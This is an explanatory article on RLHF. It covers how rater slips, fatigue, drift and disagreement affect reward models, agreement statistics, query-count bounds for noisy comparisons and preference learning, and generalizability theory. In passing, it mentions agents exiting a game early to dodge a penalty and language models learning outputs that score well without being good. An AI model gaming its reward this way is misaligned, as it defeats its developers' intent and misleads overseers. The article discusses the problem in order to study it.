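# Rater fatigue, drift and disagreement as limits on how efficiently human feedback can be used

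## How human judgments are used, and how they vary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, which is set by a rule that a designer writes. For many tasks, such as writing a good story or a tactful answer, nobody knows how to write that rule. Rules that look sensible can also produce unwanted behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that left a game early to avoid a penalty. In RLHF, people's judgments replace the rule. The modern form of the idea dates from two 2011 papers on learning from comparisons between behaviours, and developers of language models later adopted it.

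Raters are the people who give these judgments (the literature also calls them annotators, labelers or teachers). A query is one question put to one rater, and a label is the recorded answer. In most queries, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one, because people usually find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

### From the rater's screen to the reward model

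*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The standard training procedure uses the prompt, the preferred response and the other response, but not the rater's reasons, the rater's identity or the time of the judgment.

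Developers often collect more than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of some 40,000 comparisons, in which three to five raters judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and wrote a sentence or two explaining their judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the project behind InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF. Raters in that project ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled these comparisons into one pool and treated each as separate evidence, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, which means it fitted the particular examples and did worse on new ones. The comparisons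 within a ranking were too closely correlated, so the team kept each ranking together as one unit.

The reward model itself is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and response. Training adjusts the model until its numbers fit the labels. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

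P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. This predicts that about 73 of 100 labels on this pair will favour Ramaphosa and 27 will favour Zuma. A difference of 0 would give a 50–50 split, and a difference of 3 would give about 95–5. Adding ten points to both rewards would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

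Each label then moves the two rewards apart or together, by an amount proportional to how improbable that label was. Here a label for Ramaphosa widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and a label for Zuma narrows it with a weight of 0.73. The gap settles when these effects cancel, which happens when 73 percent of the labels favor Ramaphosa and 27 percent favor Zuma. The rate of contrary labels therefore determines the size of the gap, and anything that changes that rate changes the reward, even if it is unrelated to the quality of the responses.

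### From the reward model to the language model

Before any of this, developers normally train the language model to imitate good answers written by people. Once the reward model is trained, the language model produces responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, because the reward model is imperfect and, without the penalty, the language model would learn to produce responses that score well but aren't good. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it uses the same labels and, in its standard form, the same Bradley-Terry formula.

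Developers also use human judgments to test finished models. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to score responses from 1 to 7 and to choose between responses from different models. They reported that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, in 85 percent of comparisons. If the same people supply the training labels and judge the test, a good result shows mainly that training fitted those people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this kind of test "perilous" for that reason. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed the problem by hiring a second group of raters who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on some raters' labels and tested them on other raters. Accuracy fell from 72.4 percent on the raters who had supplied the training labels to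 69.6 percent on the others.

Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can now reward correct answers without human labels. Those labels matter most for tasks that a computer can't check, which tend to be the ones where people's answers vary.

### Four things that go by the name of noise

The Bradley-Terry formula treats each label as a fresh draw with a fixed probability, regardless of who the rater is or when the query comes. Statisticians call such errors independent and identically distributed. Real labels can also vary between raters and over time.

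Suppose a rater, Ana, compares two responses to the prompt "Can I eat rice that sat out overnight?" Response A reads: "No. Bacteria in warm rice can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy." Response B gives the same answer and adds a paragraph on how to cool and store rice. Ana finds the extra paragraph useful and prefers B. There are at least four ways the dataset could still end up with a label for A.

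Ana may choose A by mistake. She may prefer B but click on A, or her attention may lapse for a moment. If asked again a minute later, she would choose B.

The rater may instead meet the query in the fourth hour of a session, when she is skimming and picks whichever response she can take in at a glance. Unlike a slip, this fatigue biases her answers in the same direction for the rest of the afternoon, against long responses in general.

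Or her standard may have drifted. Over two months, several hundred padded responses have changed it, and she now prefers A every time, even when she is rested and attentive.

The label could instead come from Ben, who has preferred A since his first day because he thinks a plain question should get a short answer. Ben is as careful as Ana, but the two will keep disagreeing.

The line in the dataset is the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare it with the same rater's answer at another time:

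| Why the label is A | Same rater, a minute later | Same rater, next morning | Same rater, two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | B | B | B |
| Fatigue | A | B | B |
| Drift | A | A | B |
| Disagreement (Ben) | A | A | A |

Asking Ana the same question five times in a row and taking the majority answer would remove most of her slips. It would do little about her fatigue, and no number of repeats would resolve her disagreement with Ben.

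A rater's standard can shift because an employer changes the instructions. Raters on the InstructGPT project were told to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. There can also be lasting differences between groups of raters. Wang and colleagues found that raters from one contractor mostly gave strong verdicts while raters from another mostly hedged, but the two groups also judged different material, so the cause is uncertain.

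The example also assumes that Ana has an opinion about rice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that raters always have one. They found a rater in PRISM who saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a model's polite greeting in return, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The rater more plausibly had no opinion of the greeting and entered a number because the form required one than had an opinion and misreported it twice.

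### What agreement statistics measure

The usual check on a set of labels is to give some items to more than one rater and count how often the answers match. In the InstructGPT project, raters who supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Chance-corrected statistics take account of this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula for the most common one, Cohen's kappa:

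kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Take another invented case, in which Ana and Ben each mark 100 responses as harmful or harmless:

| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: harmful | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Ana: harmless | 6 | 85 | 91 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

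Ana and Ben agree on 90 responses. But Ana marks 91 percent as harmless and Ben 89 percent, so they would agree about 82 percent of the time even if each assigned those verdicts at random (0.91 × 0.89 for harmless, plus 0.09 × 0.11 for harmful). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.45. The InstructGPT figure of 72.6 percent also gives a kappa of about 0.45, if either response in a pair was equally likely to win. After correcting for chance, 90 percent agreement when most responses get the same label is therefore no better than 73 percent when the two labels are equally likely.

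Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels and numerical scores. For two raters with complete data, alpha is close to kappa, but not equivalent to it as James says. Alpha estimates chance from both raters' pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's label frequencies separately. In the table above, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.445.

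Lopsided answers can make chance-corrected agreement very low even when raters almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97 percent of the time, but the chance-corrected figure was 0.027 because almost every answer was the same, which left hardly any variation on which to agree. Cleaning the data beforehand raises the figure instead. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily, of 0.89 for their comparisons. They had first kept only the three labels on each pair that agreed best, and had dropped pairs where even those three lay far apart, so the 0.89 probably overstates how far the raters agreed to begin with.

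### Agreement without accuracy

Even a genuine kappa of 0.9 would not show that the labels are right. If every rater in a pool last followed South African news in 2017, they would all choose "Jacob Zuma" as the current president, and they would all be wrong. Artstein (2012) compares this to a thermometer that repeats its readings to within a tenth of a degree but is badly calibrated. Raters can also share biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is mistaken. Crude guidelines can even raise agreement, since raters told always to choose the longer response would agree almost perfectly.

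In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people judged whether pairs of records referred to the same thing, and the correct answers were known. Their kappa was 0.902 and their accuracy was 91.3 percent. They scored every true match high, but they also scored about one in six of the non-matching pairs high, which accounted for all their errors. Because they agreed so closely, they must have made many of these errors on the same pairs. A third rater with the same habits would have raised confidence in the wrong answers.

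RLHF tasks rarely have known answers, so developers often use experts' labels instead. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in automated judges, three trained raters scored each response and all gave the same score 81 percent of the time. On a sample of 210 responses that a more experienced team had also scored, the raters matched that team 91 percent of the time on average. The second figure is better evidence of accuracy, but it still measures agreement between people and would not reveal errors common to both teams.

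For some queries, it is unclear what accuracy would mean. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that raters can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or decide with some authority as representatives of the public. Ana's label is an error if she and Ben stand in for a designer who likes short answers. But if they represent the people who will use the system, neither of them is wrong about the rice, and their disagreement is part of what the developer needs to learn.

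Most theoretical bounds on how many queries are enough to learn a reward to a given accuracy assume that errors are independent across labels. Slips roughly fit that assumption, but fatigue, drift and lasting disagreement do not, because they repeat the same error in many labels. If Ana gives 100 labels for B and Ben gives 100 for A, the pooled labels without names look like 200 coin tosses, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits them with a reward gap of zero. With the names attached, they show two settled opinions, and most of the 200 labels were unnecessary. How many labels does a developer need once all four kinds of variation are taken into account, and how much does it help to know who gave each one?

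## How many queries theory requires when errors are independent

The theory of query counts starts with a simpler task than learning a reward, which is ordering items by comparing them two at a time. Suppose a developer has already ranked 1,023 responses from worst to best and wants to place a new one, which could go in any of 1,024 positions. Comparing it with the middle response rules out half of the positions. Each further comparison, with the middle of the remaining responses, halves the positions again, so 10 comparisons leave only one. This method, called binary search, takes log₂ n comparisons for n positions.

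Ranking everything from scratch takes more comparisons. There are n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 ways to order n responses, and a comparison has two outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the orders still possible. Any method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 8,530 for 1,000 responses. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977. Both figures grow as n log₂ n.

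These counts assume that every answer is right. If each answer instead has probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, then at p = 0.16 all ten answers in the binary search will be right only about 17 percent of the time, and ordinary binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer.

### Repeating a query

The simplest remedy is to put the same query k times and take the majority answer. On average k(1−p) answers are right and kp are wrong, so the right answer leads by k(1−2p). Chance typically moves that lead up or down by no more than about √k. Since k grows faster than √k, enough repetition makes a wrong majority as unlikely as the developer wants. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, makes this precise:

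P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−k(1−2p)² / 2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of error that the developer will accept, and solving for k gives

k = 2 ln(1/δ) / (1−2p)²

The number of repetitions, k, is therefore of order log(1/δ)/(1−2p)². Extra certainty adds relatively little to k, since cutting δ from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises it by only half. Less reliable answers add much more. For δ = 1 percent, k is about 20 when p is 0.16, 230 when p is 0.40 and 920 when p is 0.45. The inequality overestimates k (an exact calculation shows that 9 answers are enough when p is 0.16), but it is right about how k grows.

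Stopping early saves more queries. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses a rule that, after every answer, updates the probability that each response is the better one and stops once one of these probabilities passes 1−δ. With p = 0.16 and δ = 0.01, the rule stops when one response is three answers ahead, which takes about 4.4 queries on average.

### Information per answer

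Repeating every comparison is still an inefficient way to sort. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022) show in *Noisy Sorting Capacity* that any fixed number of repeats fails as the list grows, because a longer list needs more comparisons and the majority answer to each one could be wrong. The number of repeats per comparison has to grow with log n, which raises the total to order n log² n. Better methods use few queries on each step and go back when later answers conflict with earlier ones. Gu and Xu cite a 1994 algorithm that does this and brings the total back down to order n log n.

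How far any method can go depends on how much one answer reveals. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is what a reliable yes-or-no answer reveals if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An answer that is wrong with probability p carries at most

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

H(p), the binary entropy, is 0 when answers are always right, so each answer carries a full bit. It is 1 when p is one half, because each answer is then a coin toss and carries no information. An unknown order of n responses takes log₂(n!) bits to specify. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues prove that sorting therefore takes at least about log₂(n!)/(1−H(p)) queries on average, however the algorithm chooses them.

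That lower limit turns out to be slightly too low. Gu and Xu found the exact number of queries that is both necessary and sufficient, as n becomes large and the chance of any mistake in the final order goes to zero:

[ 1/(1−H(p)) + 1/((1−2p) log₂((1−p)/p)) ] × n log₂ n

Finding the order takes n log₂ n bits, and each answer supplies 1−H(p) bits, which gives the term 1/(1−H(p)). The term 1/((1−2p) log₂((1−p)/p)) accounts for the queries needed to confirm that the order is right. Even if the developer already had a finished ranking, checking it would require comparing each response with its neighbour, and each of those n comparisons would need an error rate below about 1/n. The stopping rule above achieves that with log₂ n/((1−2p) log₂((1−p)/p)) queries for each comparison.

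The two query requirements add because almost no queries serve both purposes. Gu and Xu's proof shows this by cutting the sorted list into short runs of neighbours. Queries between runs have to supply nearly all the information about the order, while queries within runs have to do nearly all the checking.

For 1,000 responses and p = 0.16, the formula gives about 34,000 queries, although it is exact only for very long lists. Merge sort with the early-stopping rule, set to get the whole ranking right 99 percent of the time, would take about 120,000.

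### Getting the error rate from agreement

All of these formulas need a value for p, which developers usually have to work out from how often raters agree. Suppose two raters agree on 73 percent of comparisons, which is close to the figure for the InstructGPT project. Suppose also that every comparison has one right answer and that the raters err independently, each at rate p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

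(1−p)² + p² = 0.73

The solution below one half is p = 0.161, so each answer is wrong about 16 percent of the time and carries 1 − H(0.161) ≈ 0.36 bits.

If two raters err independently with the same probability p, they disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2p(1−p). A 27 percent disagreement rate therefore implies an error rate of about 16.1 percent. Raters who erred 27 percent of the time would agree on only 61 percent of comparisons. Mistaking the disagreement rate for the error rate cuts the estimated information per answer from 0.36 bits to 0.16 and more than doubles the estimated number of queries needed.

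| Error rate p | Agreement between two such raters | Bits per answer | Queries to sort, as a multiple of the error-free number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 82% | 0.53 | 2.3 |
| 0.161 | 73% | 0.36 | 3.4 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 0.16 | 7.8 |
| 0.40 | 52% | 0.03 | 43 |

The agreement rate also gives the number of repeats needed for a reliable majority. Under the same assumptions, (1−2p)² equals twice the agreement rate minus one, here 0.46. If both responses are equally likely to win, this is also Cohen's kappa. The number of repeats is then 2 ln(1/δ) divided by kappa, so halving kappa doubles it.

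The conversion is accurate only if its assumptions hold. If the two raters share mistakes, the true error rate is above 16 percent, and if they differ as Ana and Ben did about the rice, p isn't an error rate.

### Learning a reward instead of a ranking

A ranking covers only the responses in it, but a developer needs scores for responses that no rater has seen. Theorists of preference learning therefore usually assume that the reward depends on features that all responses share. In Liu and colleagues' version, a language model turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The dimension d is 4,096 for Meta's LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Learning the reward means estimating d weights, and a label on one pair of responses also gives information about every other pair with similar features.

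Query counts also depend on the reward gap, Δ, which Ji, He and Gu (2024) define in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* as the smallest difference in reward, over all prompts, between the best response and any worse one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater comparing two responses whose rewards differ by Δ picks the worse one with probability p = 1/(1+e^Δ). For small gaps, 1−2p is close to Δ/2, so the number of repeats needed, which is of order log(1/δ)/(1−2p)², becomes of order 4 log(1/δ)/Δ². By the majority formula, 99 percent confidence requires about 43 repeats when the gap is 1 and about 3,700 when it is 0.1.

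Near-ties can account for most of the queries a project needs. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a simulated human–robot system in which the best method needed about 413 queries to predict preferences with 10 percent error on a test set balanced across reward gaps. On a test set without the closest pairs, it reached the same error after about 50.

In each round of Ji and colleagues' algorithm, a prompt arrives and the algorithm picks two responses. It sends them to a rater only if the labels so far leave the difference between their rewards uncertain by more than a threshold. With high probability, the total number of queries is at most of order d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, no matter how many rounds there are, so the algorithm eventually stops needing labels.

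The d²/Δ² figure comes from counting the queries whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold Γ. Each one reduces the uncertainty along some combination of the d features, and only about d/Γ² can occur before none exceeds the threshold. Telling the best response from the runner-up requires the remaining uncertainty to be smaller than Δ. With d weights to estimate, Γ must therefore be about Δ/√d. Substituting that into d/Γ² gives d²/Δ².

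The algorithm needs to know Δ in advance, which is a difficulty, though Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values. The bound is also very large. With d = 4,096 and Δ = 1, d²/Δ² is about 17 million, before any constants. InstructGPT used around 30,000 pieces of human feedback, according to *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023). The bound is an upper limit that covers the hardest reward function with that many features, and the rewards developers learn in practice probably vary along far fewer directions. It is therefore better evidence of how the number of queries scales with d and Δ than of how many queries a project will need.

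Sekhari and colleagues had earlier proved a bound with the same d²/Δ², but multiplied by A³, where A is the number of candidate responses to each prompt. Their algorithm doesn't need to know Δ. They also proved a lower bound for algorithms that keep regret, the total reward lost over T rounds by giving responses other than the best one, to order √(AT) in the worst case. Any such algorithm needs at least order A/Δ² queries on some problem. The factor 1/Δ² is therefore unavoidable in general, but Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the factor d² can be improved.

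### Trading queries against lost reward

If gaps can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of queries will settle every comparison, and the developer has to decide how much reward to give up. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, quantify this tradeoff. Their algorithm queries a rater about two outputs only if pairs of reward functions, drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the labels so far, differ about those outputs by more than a tolerance on average. Ignoring d and other factors, regret is of order T^(1−β) and the number of queries is of order T^(2β), where the developer can set β anywhere from 0 to ½.

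With β = ¼, the algorithm makes about 1,000 queries over a million rounds and loses about 0.03 per round. Raising β to ½ cuts the loss to 0.001 per round, but the algorithm then queries a rater in every round. Halving the average loss always takes four times as many queries. Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound implies that no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff as T grows, though Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d may be loose.

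If a developer cares only about the finished model and not about reward lost during training, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) show in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that order κd³/ε² queries are enough to produce, with high probability, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. Here too, halving ε quadruples the number of queries.

The factor κ grows with the largest possible difference in reward. Large differences are easy to judge, but the labels give little information about their size, which the algorithm needs to estimate the weights. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the information that a label gives about the weights is proportional to P(1−P), where P is the probability that the rater prefers the first response. This product is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.045 for a reward gap of 3. Raters nearly always choose the higher-reward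 response whether the gap is 3 or 4, so their labels do little to distinguish the two.

### Bounds that fit the problem at hand

The bounds so far depend on a few summary numbers, such as d and the smallest gap, and two problems that share those numbers can differ greatly in difficulty. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a bound that depends on the particular set of pairs. Their goal is to predict the preferred response correctly in every pair of a fixed pool, with probability at least 1−δ. The main term of the bound is proportional to

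ρ* = min over allocations of [ max over pairs of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)² ]

An allocation divides the queries among the pairs, and the variance is what would remain after one query's worth of labels divided in that way. Under any allocation, some pair is the hardest to settle, because the labels give little information about it or because its gap is small. The quantity ρ* is the difficulty of the hardest pair under the best allocation. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. Their ρ* is at most about 3 times the matching quantity in the lower bound if no gap is larger than 3, and at most about 19 times if gaps can reach 5. The full bound also includes start-up queries, whose number grows roughly as d², so the improvement matters most when a few close pairs account for most of the difficulty.

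Their example of such a problem has d pairs, each depending on a different feature. All the gaps are 1 except one, which is a small ε. A classical design reduces uncertainty about every pair equally and needs order d/ε² queries. Zhao and Jun's simpler, greedy method chooses the pair whose winner is most in doubt, meaning the one whose confidence interval for the gap extends furthest past zero. It drops each easy pair as soon as the winner is clear and needs order d + 1/ε² queries. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the greedy method needs 200 queries and the classical design needs 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raters would see the same close pair in about half of the 200 queries.

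### What the bounds assume

All of these results for preference learning assume a single reward function. Liu and colleagues note that the standard model implicitly gives every rater the same preferences, so the bounds are on the number of queries needed to find one correct set of weights. They don't apply when the correct weights differ between raters.

The bounds also assume that the same noise model applies to every answer. The sorting results use the same p throughout. The preference-learning results let the error rate vary with the reward gap, but they use the same curve to relate the two for careful and careless raters. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list their reliance on the Bradley-Terry model as a limitation of their work.

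Independence requires that each repetition of a query produce a fresh error. Gu and Xu include this requirement in their definition of a comparison, and they point out that no method can reliably recover the full order if an algorithm can compare each pair only once. When repeating a query gives the same error, theorists settle for an approximate order, as in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025). Zhao and Jun's main algorithm relies especially heavily on fresh errors. After choosing its queries adaptively, it puts all of them to raters a second time and fits the final reward to the new labels alone, because the statistical guarantee doesn't hold for queries chosen based on earlier answers.

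The theory also assumes that raters don't change over time. Sekhari and colleagues let an adversary choose the prompts, so their bound holds under any shift in what users ask, but the same preference function must generate the labels in every round.

Finally, the theorems count every query equally, whether the rater is choosing between two one-line answers or two long essays. Efficient algorithms favour pairs whose winner is in doubt, and raters probably take longer to judge those, so a method that halves the number of queries may save less than half of the raters' time.

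## Generalizability theory: dividing rating error into its sources

Classical test theory, which psychologists built for exams and questionnaires, rests on an assumption close to the one behind the query bounds. It splits each observed score into a true score and one random error, and it takes the errors of different observations to be independent. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured. If a single observation has reliability ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k observations:

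reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula does not account for the source of the k observations, so it gives the same prediction for four scores from one rater as for four scores from four raters.

Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of generalizability*, redefined reliability as how well one observation represents all the others that the investigator would have accepted in its place. For example, a psychologist interprets a child's IQ score the same way regardless of which colleague gave the test or on which day. The set of acceptable observations is the "universe", and the child's average over it is the "universe score", which replaces the true score. Error is whatever makes one observation differ from that average, so it can have several sources, such as the tester and the day. The 1963 paper dealt with observations that vary in one respect, and Gleser,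 Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) extended the theory to several in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*.

The object of measurement is whatever the investigator wants to tell apart. In an exam this is the students, and in preference labelling it is usually the items, which are pairs of responses. A facet is a condition of measurement that varies, such as the rater or the occasion. Raters and items are crossed if every rater judges every item, and raters are nested within items if each item has its own raters. A crossed design can separate a severe rater from a poor response, but a nested design can't because the severe rater judges only some of the responses.

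Relative error includes only what can change the order of the items, while absolute error also includes what raises or lowers all their scores together. If Ana and Ben both score every response, and Ana scores each one a point lower than Ben does, her severity doesn't change the order and counts only as absolute error. Her severity would matter to a developer who keeps all responses that score above 5.

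### Items, raters and occasions

Suppose raters score each pair from −3 to 3, where a positive score means that they prefer response A, the one on the left of the screen. The score that rater r gives to item i on occasion o is then a sum:

score = overall mean + item + rater + occasion + item×rater + item×occasion + rater×occasion + residual

| Component | Meaning for preference labels |
|---|---|
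| Item | How strongly raters in general prefer A in this pair |
| Rater | One rater's constant lean towards A, such as a habit of choosing the left-hand response |
| Occasion | A lean towards A that all raters share on one day, perhaps after a change to the screen |
| Item × rater | One rater's lasting departure from the others on a particular pair, such as Ben's preference for the short answer about rice |
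| Item × occasion | A change by all raters on a particular pair, such as the one about South Africa's president after Zuma left office |
| Rater × occasion | One rater's lean towards A on one day |
| Residual | Slips, and anything else peculiar to one rater, one pair and one occasion |

If raters scored responses one at a time, the rater component would be severity. In a comparison, severity cancels because a severe rater marks both responses down, leaving only the rater's tendency to favor the response on one side.

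Fatigue doesn't have a row of its own, and where it appears depends on how the analyst labels the responses. When Ana is tired and picks whatever is shorter, she favours A in some pairs and B in others, so her fatigue is counted in the residual with her slips. An analyst who suspected this could relabel every pair so that A is the longer response. Ana's fatigue would then lower her average score for the afternoon and appear as rater × occasion variance.

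The theory takes the seven effects to be uncorrelated, so the total variance is the sum of seven variance components.

### Estimating the components, then changing the design

In a generalizability study, or G study, several raters judge the same items, ideally on more than one occasion, and the analyst estimates the variance components. In a decision study, or D study, the analyst then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of untried designs.

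For a simple table of items by raters, with one score in each cell, the item component is

item variance = (mean square for items − residual mean square) / number of raters

The mean square for items is the variance of the items' average scores, multiplied by the number of raters. Those averages would differ a little through error even if all the items were equally good, and subtracting the residual mean square removes that part. When each rater scores each item only once, the residual mixes lasting disagreement with slips, and separating them requires the same rater to judge the same item again.

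To predict the reliability of a new design, the analyst divides each error component by the number of conditions that the design averages over. For n_r raters who each judge every item on the same n_o occasions,

relative error = item×rater / n_r + item×occasion / n_o + residual / (n_r × n_o)

generalizability coefficient = item variance / (item variance + relative error)

*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) shows how a D study's prediction can differ from the classical one. In its hypothetical writing exam, each student writes three essays and the same two raters score them all, which gives a coefficient of 0.74. If the number of essays doubles, Spearman-Brown predicts 0.85, but the D study predicts 0.82 because extra essays don't reduce the two raters' disagreements about particular students that persist across essays. If each of the original three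 essays had its own pair of raters, the coefficient would rise to 0.76 with the same number of scores, because the individual biases of six raters average out better than those of two.

### The ceiling on asking one rater again

In another invented case, the item variance is 1.0, the item×rater variance is 0.5 and the residual variance is 0.8. The residual includes all changes between occasions, which are assumed to be independent between raters. For n_r raters and n_o occasions, the coefficient is 1 / (1 + 0.5/n_r + 0.8/(n_r × n_o)).

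| Design | Labels per item | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, asked once | 1 | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| Two raters, asked once | 2 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| One rater, asked four times | 4 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Two raters, asked twice | 4 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Four raters, asked once | 4 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| One rater, asked without limit | unlimited | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Collecting more labels from one rater reduces the 0.8 of error variance that changes between repetitions, but not the 0.5 that comes from the rater, so the coefficient can't rise above 1/1.5, or 0.67. One label from each of two raters gives a slightly higher coefficient than four labels from one rater. One label from each of three raters gives 0.70, which is above the limit for a single rater.

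The Spearman-Brown formula would predict a reliability of 0.75 for four labels and 0.99 for a hundred, regardless of who gave them. But a hundred labels from one rater have a reliability of only 0.66. Query bounds that rely on repetition have the same error when a developer gives one person all the repeats, because they treat all 1.3 of the error variance as independent across repeats.

The ceiling depends on how the error divides between item×rater variance and residual variance. If the item×rater variance were 0.1 and the residual 1.2, a single label would be as reliable as before, but the ceiling would be 0.91. Four labels from one rater would have a reliability of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for one label from each of four raters. A developer who knows only the reliability of single labels can't distinguish the two cases. The same arithmetic can help set a labelling budget, but only after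 a G study has measured the variance components.

The ceiling also depends on whose preferences the developer wants to know. If an assistant serves only Ana, her departures from other raters aren't errors, so the 0.5 is added to the item variance. One label from her then gives a coefficient of 1.5/2.3, or 0.65, and four give 0.88. With enough labels, the coefficient can get as close to 1 as the developer likes. Generalizability theorists call this treating the rater facet as fixed.

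### Components in real ratings

*Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes a study that included items, raters and occasions. Job analysts at 11 American field centres read job descriptions and rated how much reasoning each job required on a six-point scale, then rated them again on a second occasion. The analysis included two analysts from each centre. The variance was 0.74 for jobs, 0.06 for the analysts' severity, 0.13 for the job × analyst interaction and 0.22 for the residual. Components involving occasions were 0.01 or less.

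One rating had a coefficient of 0.64, counting severity as error, and the average of four analysts' ratings had a coefficient of 0.86. The same components imply that averaging one analyst's ratings over any number of occasions would raise the coefficient to at most about 0.80. This ceiling is higher than in the invented case because the analysts disagreed less about particular jobs, but it is still below the coefficient for four analysts who each rate once.

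The studies differ greatly in how much of the variance comes from raters. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2021) analysed five experts' scores for 78 candidates for management jobs. The candidate × rater component was 0.01 percent of the variance, so going from one rater to five raised the coefficient only from 0.87 to 0.89. The experts compared each candidate's work with reference answers, which may be why they ranked the candidates so similarly.

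At the other extreme, *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports a study in which three annotators judged emojis that language models had chosen to go with sentences. The object of measurement is the language model, because the benchmark is meant to rank models. Differences between annotators made up 22.1 percent of the total variation, and differences between models made up 0.7 percent. Gemma-3-27B ranked first when all three annotators were included, but leaving out one of them put Claude 3 Haiku first, and leaving out another put Mistral Large first. With three annotators, the coefficient would not reach 0.8 however many sentences were added, although adding items is the usual way to enlarge a benchmark. With the study's 290 sentences, reaching 0.8 would take 27 annotators.

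### Essay scores from people and from AI models

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) compared human and AI raters in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Thirty American college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained examiners and seven AI models scored every text from 0 to 6. For a design with two tasks of each kind and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

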